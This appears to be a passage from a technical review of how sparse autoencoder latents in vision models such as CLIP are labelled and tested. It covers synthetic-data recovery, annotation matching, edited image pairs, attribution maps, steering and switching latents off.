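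Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an SAE has learned the features that produced the data. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the result depends heavily on the type of SAE and the data.

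There is much less evidence for vision. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues compare trained SAEs from four layers of a CLIP ViT-B/32 with SAEs with entirely random weights. They show ImageNet pictures that activate some rare latents at different strengths, but give no scores. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 look more coherent than random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 remain ambiguous. Korznikov and colleagues describe the difference as "not always sharp". Selected pictures cannot show how often a random latent would get a good label.

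A stronger test would be to label the latents of an ordinary vision SAE and of one with a frozen encoder, then score both sets of labels by correlation on the same held-out images. Klotz and colleagues take a step in this direction by including untrained SAEs in their comparison with human annotations. If both sets scored about equally well, the labels could still describe the latents usefully, but their accuracy would not be evidence that training had found the vision network's own features.

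## Testing a label by changing the image or the latent

A label can predict a latent's activations on new photographs and still be wrong about what causes them, because many things appear together in photographs. Klotz and colleagues found an example using COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with annotated objects. In one SAE, they identified the latent that best matched the annotation "sports ball". Its four strongest images were all tennis pictures, and at least one showed no ball. A direct way to test whether the latent responds to the ball or to tennis is to erase only the ball from a picture and see whether the latent still fires.

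### Matching latents to human annotations

Klotz and colleagues first matched latents to annotated concepts, then edited images to test the matches. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. The images came from COCO, which has 80 object categories, and CUB, which has bird photographs labeled with 312 attributes such as bill shape. For each image, they scored a latent as 1 if its value exceeded zero and 0 otherwise, then compared these scores with the annotations, which are also 0s and 1s.

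Feature splitting can leave an attribute without any single latent that matches it well. Klotz and colleagues therefore let several latents stand for one attribute and choose them with a greedy procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

1. Score every latent against the images that show the attribute, and take the best one.
2. Cross off the attribute's images on which that latent is active.
3. Score all the latents again, using only the attribute images that remain, and add the best one to the set. The set counts as active on an image if any of its latents is.
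4. Stop when a new latent no longer improves the F1 score between the whole set and the original attribute, or when the set has three latents.

The score for choosing a latent is

F_β = (1 + β²)·both / ((1 + β²)·both + β²·missed + extra)

Here "both" counts images that show the attribute and activate the latent, "missed" counts those that only show the attribute, and "extra" counts those that only activate the latent. With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1 score. Klotz and colleagues recommend β = 0.5, which makes an extra image count four times as much as a missed one. The procedure then prefers a latent whose active images nearly all show the attribute, even if it misses many others that do. (They call this favouring precision, but in the terms used here it is recall.)

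Suppose an attribute appears in images 1 to 6 out of ten, and the dictionary has three latents.

| Latent | Active on images | F1 | F0.5, first round | F0.5, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| C | 1 to 8 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

With F0.5, the procedure takes A first and crosses off images 1 to 4. Only images 5 and 6 remain, so it takes B next. Together, A and B cover the attribute exactly, so their F1 score is 1. Adding C would lower this to 0.86, so the procedure stops. If it had used F1 to choose latents, it would have started with C, crossed off all six images and stopped with an F1 score of 0.86.

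The matching score for an SAE is the F1 score of the chosen sets, averaged over attributes. The procedure combines the latents in a set with OR. The printed formula uses AND, which must be a mistake, because A and B are never active together and their set would score 0.

Because the procedure combines latents with OR, it can repair only some kinds of splitting. It works when each latent covers some of the cases, as with ten latents for ten dog breeds. If "striped belly" is split into one latent for stripes and another for bellies, the right combination is AND, because OR would also include every striped wing and every plain belly.

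Sets of latents still matched the annotations better than single latents did in all four types of SAE tested (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU). Choosing the set greedily matters because the latents that individually match an attribute best tend to cover the same images. For a Matryoshka SAE on COCO, the greedy procedure, allowed up to ten latents, scored 0.34 with a dictionary of 256 latents and 0.40 with 2,048. When Klotz and colleagues took the ten best individual matches instead, the scores fell to 0.08 and 0.16. Each score is the improvement over an untrained SAE of the same size. Without this correction, larger dictionaries would look better than they are, because even an untrained SAE matches more attributes by chance when it has more latents.

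With the limit raised to 20 latents, half of CUB's attributes needed no more than five. Many of these attributes would therefore be poor labels for any one of the latents that represent them.

All the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the raw embeddings to predict each attribute, so the embeddings contain information about the attributes that the matched latents miss. Part of this gap may come from the matching rule, which joins latents with OR and so cannot require both stripes and a belly. A probe can require both because it adds up evidence from the whole embedding.

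### Which scores notice an untrained SAE

Klotz and colleagues, like Korznikov and colleagues, ran a sanity check. They compared trained vision SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. On both data sets, COCO and CUB, the matching score was lower for both controls than for the trained SAEs, while the MonoSemanticity score barely differed. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which measures how well latents predict annotated attributes, was lower for the controls on COCO but hardly differed on CUB. CKNNA, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the embedding space remain neighbours in the code, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

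This is a serious problem for anyone who uses an average MonoSemanticity score to argue that an SAE has learned meaningful latents. It matters less for judging single latents, the score's original purpose. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score wasn't designed to rate a whole SAE, and an average over thousands of latents can hide a few hundred very clean ones.

### Editing one attribute at a time

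Even a high matching score is based on correlation. To test the matches, Klotz and colleagues used the image editor Flux2 to build two collections of image pairs, in which the two images of each pair differ in one annotated concept.

For **synCUB**, the researchers gave the editor a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the target attribute, such as a spotted breast. They told it to change only that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background. Of 3,063 edited pairs, 2,933 passed the checks, covering 43 attributes. For **synCOCO**, the editor removed every instance of one object from a scene. They only removed objects, because replacing one with another, such as a table with a car, would often produce an implausible picture. They generated 9,000 pairs and kept 2,534.

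A person checked every pair kept in synCOCO. In synCUB, people checked only the pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. When the researchers later checked a sample without knowing which pairs the classifier had flagged, they rejected 10.7% of the unflagged ones, so about one in ten of the unflagged edits may be faulty.

The score for these pairs is the targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore. When an edit replaces a solid breast with a spotted one, it adds one attribute and removes another, and each has its own set of matched latents. A set counts as 1 if any of its latents is active and 0 otherwise. For each pair,

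δ_add = (state of the added attribute's set after the edit) − (its state before)

δ_rem = (state of the removed attribute's set after the edit) − (its state before)

Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add and Δ_rem, and

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose in 100 pairs the added attribute's set switches on 60 times and off 5 times, so Δ_add = 0.55. If the removed attribute's set switches off 50 times and on 10 times, Δ_rem = −0.40. The TAPAScore is then 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95. The maximum is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added, so Δ_add is 0.

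A latent that depends on the background should keep the same activation, because the edit doesn't change the background. If the "sports ball" latent remained active after the editor erased the ball, "tennis" would be the better label. However, the score only counts changes between zero and non-zero activation. A latent that dropped from 9 to 1 when the ball was erased would count as unchanged, even though most of its activation depended on the ball.

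The TAPAScore separated trained SAEs from the controls more clearly than any other score. It fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. The table shows how it changed with dictionary size for CLIP.

| SAE type | CUB: size with the best matching score | CUB: response to edits | COCO: response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | rises and falls with matching | falls beyond about 1,024 |
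| Matryoshka | 256 | rises and falls with matching | best at 2,048, but lower overall than the other types |
| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls beyond about 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly level | falls only at 4,096 |

The TopK results on CUB show most clearly the risk of relying on correlation. As the dictionary grew, the latents matched the annotations better on ordinary photographs but responded less reliably when the attribute itself changed. Across all the SAEs tested on COCO, the matching score for sets of latents barely predicted the response to edits, and for single latents the two were negatively correlated.

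Klotz and colleagues conclude that medium-sized dictionaries are the most interpretable, but this may not hold for the dictionaries used in most labelling work. A ViT-L/14 class token has 1,024 numbers, so a dictionary of 256 or 512 latents is smaller than the vector it encodes. The larger SAEs may also have had too few training images. On CUB, the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs' reconstruction error on test images rose with dictionary size, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With DINOv2, the response to edits declined less at large sizes, and on CUB the Matryoshka SAE responded best at the largest sizes.

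The limit of three latents per attribute may also explain some of the decline. If a large dictionary spread "spotted breast" over a dozen latents, an edited bird could activate only latents outside the chosen three, and the score would record no response. Repeating the test with a higher limit at each dictionary size would show how much this matters.

Klotz and colleagues also checked how often an edit switched the latents matched to attributes it had left alone. This happened in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but on synCUB an edit to one part of the bird still switched the latents matched to about a fifth of the unedited attributes. The cause could be faulty edits, latents shared between attributes or traces left by the editing software. Running photographs through the editor with an instruction to change nothing would isolate the effect of the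 software.

### The patches that make a latent fire

Edited pairs test concepts that somebody has already annotated. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* starts instead from a latent's activation on one image and works back to the parts of the image that produced it. The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE on each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14. For an active latent, their method has three steps:

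1. Take the token where the latent is most active, and record the activation.
2. Send this value backwards through the SAE's encoder and then through the transformer. At each layer, a rule called AttnLRP divides the value among the inputs according to their estimated contributions, including those that reached the token through attention.
3. Record how much of the value arrives at each patch of the original image.

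The resulting map is the latent's effective receptive field, and it can differ greatly from the activation map. One latent, which the researchers call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. According to the study, the latent is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

To find out how common such cases are, the researchers inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches were away from the patches that caused the activation. These latents were rare before layer 9, where all of them fired on the class token. They became more common with depth and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Many represented abstract or composite concepts, such as "knight in armour" and "three".

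With only 100 latents, a count of 14 is compatible with a true share of roughly 8% to 22%, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. Ro and colleagues, using the shifted crops described earlier, classed 15% of latents as global in a CLIP model of the same design. The two studies used different criteria, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence, but both results suggest that most latents fire close to the part of the image that activates them.

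For some latents, a label based on a heat map can be badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues' black masks would show the model describing the "Despair" latent only a piece of floor, and a heat map over the whole picture would still highlight that floor. Using the attribution map to choose the visible patches would keep the pills and probably the face.

An attribution map alone does not show how parts of an image combine to activate a latent. Suppose the map attributes 5 of a latent's activation of 8 to the pills, 2.5 to the face and 0.5 to everything else. The latent could respond to pills alone, and more strongly when there is also a face, or it could respond only when both are present. Erasing the pills and the face separately would distinguish these cases. The better label would be "pills" in the first case and a phrase such as "pills beside an unhappy face" in the second.

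### What a latent does to the output

The tests above change the image to find what activates a latent. Steering keeps the image fixed and changes the latent, which shows how the latent affects the network's output. A latent's effect on the output can differ from what activates it, and the most direct measurements of this difference come from language models.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens (words or word fragments) that the latent's decoder vector most directly promotes in the model's output. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much more likely the most favoured of the 20 becomes when the latent's activation is raised in the middle of a neutral sentence.

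A latent in layer 8 of one Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and increasing its activation led the model to write about hair. Few latents scored high on both. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network, and output scores in the last third.

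Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective, but that figure compares their results with an earlier study's. In their own runs, steering scored 0.293 and 0.387 in two layers without the filter, and 0.546 and 0.470 with the strictest filter. The filter therefore improved steering by a factor of about 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. Other differences between the two studies must account for the rest of the reported gain.

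Given these results, if raising a latent labelled "dog" does not change the output, the label may still accurately describe which images activate it. A successful steering test can also mislead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of a small artificial network, points out that a decoder vector can lie in exactly the right direction while the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present. Steering with that latent could produce the right concept, even though images of the concept would not activate it.

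### Steering CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how latents affect CLIP's output. They set one latent to a high value on every patch, ran the rest of the image encoder and compared the resulting embedding with 5,000 words. They then used a softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes in these probabilities over all the words, averaged over images.

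If a latent moves all the probability to one word that was previously unlikely, its score is about 1. If it divides the probability equally among ten such words, the score is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, the paper's threshold for calling a latent steerable. In a sample of 12,000 latents from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) passed. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". Another latent, "apache", spread the probability over words related to helicopters, including "aircraft" and "rescue".

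Other latents had almost no effect, or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that such latents may not matter to CLIP's output, may work only together with others, or may represent something missing from the vocabulary. Setting a latent to an extreme value could also push the network into states that no photograph produces.

A high steerability score does not confirm a latent's label, because the score is calculated without the label. A latent labelled "castle" from its top images could score 1 if steering it moved all the probability to "dragon". A latent that raised the probability of two unrelated words equally would still score 0.5. To test labels this way, one would first name each latent from images, then check whether steering raises the probability of that name or a close synonym.

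Joseph and colleagues report that latents give access to about 11% of the vocabulary, compared with 1% for neurons. They sampled a quarter of each kind of unit, or about 12,000 latents and only 192 of the layer's 768 neurons. The latents gave access to roughly 550 words and the neurons to 50, so the neurons gave access to more words per unit. A similar share of latents and neurons were steerable. The dictionary gives access to more words because it has far more units. This is useful for control, but it is not evidence that a typical latent has a cleaner effect than a typical neuron.

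### Switching latents off

Removing a latent is simpler than raising it because there is no strength to tune, which is why Li used removal in a study of retrained SAEs. Removal also keeps the network closer to its normal operation, since every latent is inactive on many ordinary images. Bau and colleagues ran this kind of test when they removed tree units from an image generator.

Joseph and colleagues removed latents from CLIP to stop it relying on misleading cues. Hair colour can mislead CLIP when it classifies celebrity portraits by gender, so they set to zero the latents that were more active on average for people with blond hair. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers, while removing neurons selected in the same way raised it to at most 78.9%. On Waterbirds, removing latents related to the background raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.4%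 to 24.6%, a much smaller effect than Rao and colleagues achieved by removing background latents from a trained classifier.

A third test used photographs with a misleading word written on them. Removing 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one data set and by 4 to 6 percentage points on two others, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. So printed words influence the model's predictions through these latents as a group. The experiment cannot show that "printed word" is the right label for any particular latent. The researchers found the latents by comparing images with and without added text, and did not use labels to choose them.

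Both kinds of intervention can produce misleading results if they damage the output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) changed three latents of a language model together and counted how often a group of related words appeared in answers to neutral prompts. The words appeared in 2.8% of answers without steering and in 88.9% at a strength of +500. At +1,000 the figure was 2.8% again, because every answer had broken down. At −500 the words disappeared entirely, but the model was producing placeholder text for every kind of prompt. Someone who counted only the words would have concluded that suppressing the latents had removed the concept.

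Steering can also degrade generated images. When Kulkarni and colleagues steered an image generator from a blank white picture, ordinary SAE latents tended to give noisier results than units they had trained for chosen concepts. A poor picture could mean that the label is wrong, that the latent has little influence on the generator, or that the steering was too strong.

The direction of the change also matters. In one check in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the latent with the largest absolute cosine similarity to a feature pointed almost directly away from it. Raising the latent pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU cut it off, so the measured effect was exactly 0. A researcher who ignored the sign of the cosine would have recorded the latent as having no effect.

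### Reconstruction and the task

The latents that are most active on an image may not be the ones that determine how the network classifies it. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, which favors representing whatever makes up most of the vector. Suppose a picture of a tractor activates a "sky" latent at 5 and a "large wheel" latent at 1, with decoder vectors of length 1 at right angles. Leaving out "sky" adds 5² = 25 to the squared error, while leaving out "large wheel" adds 1. Yet the wheel may matter far more for distinguishing a tractor from a lawn mower.

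Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, call this mismatch the reconstruction-vs-task saliency gap. They tried to measure it by steering CLIP in two ways. The first multiplies all of an image's active latents by the same factor, decodes the result and adds the change to the original class token. It raised zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.0% to 68.1% with a ViT-B/16, its largest gain there.

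The second method selects latents using the 50 training images most similar to the test image. It divides these images into two groups by class, then adds the latents typical of the first group and subtracts those typical of the second. Accuracy rose to 85.4% when the researchers used the images' true classes, and was 79.1% when they used CLIP's predicted classes. They conclude that useful latents exist and that the main difficulty is identifying them.

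Their own algebra suggests a different reading. For a class token x, a decoder offset b and a reconstruction error ε = x̂ − x, the first method adds

α(x − b) + αε

where α sets the overall strength. If the reconstruction were perfect, ε would be zero and the individual latents would drop out of the formula. Every perfect dictionary would give the same result, whatever its latents meant, because the method simply moves the image away from the average image. The gain of about four points is therefore not evidence that the latents are meaningful.

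The same holds for the selective method. It subtracts the average decoded code of one group from that of the other. If reconstruction is perfect, the result equals the difference between the groups' average embeddings. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested this difference as a baseline without an SAE, and it reached 84.1%, 1.3 points less than with the SAE. On Tiny-ImageNet, with true classes, the baseline was better than the SAE method in both CLIP models. Most of the large gain must therefore come from the neighbours and their class labels.

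The gap is still plausible, and Kulkarni and colleagues' finding that latents with low label scores contributed heavily to reconstruction is consistent with it. To measure the gap directly, one could remove each active latent for an image in turn and record the rise in reconstruction error and the change in the predicted class's score. If these two measures ranked the latents differently, the labels of the most active latents could describe the tractor picture accurately and still give the wrong reasons for the prediction "tractor".
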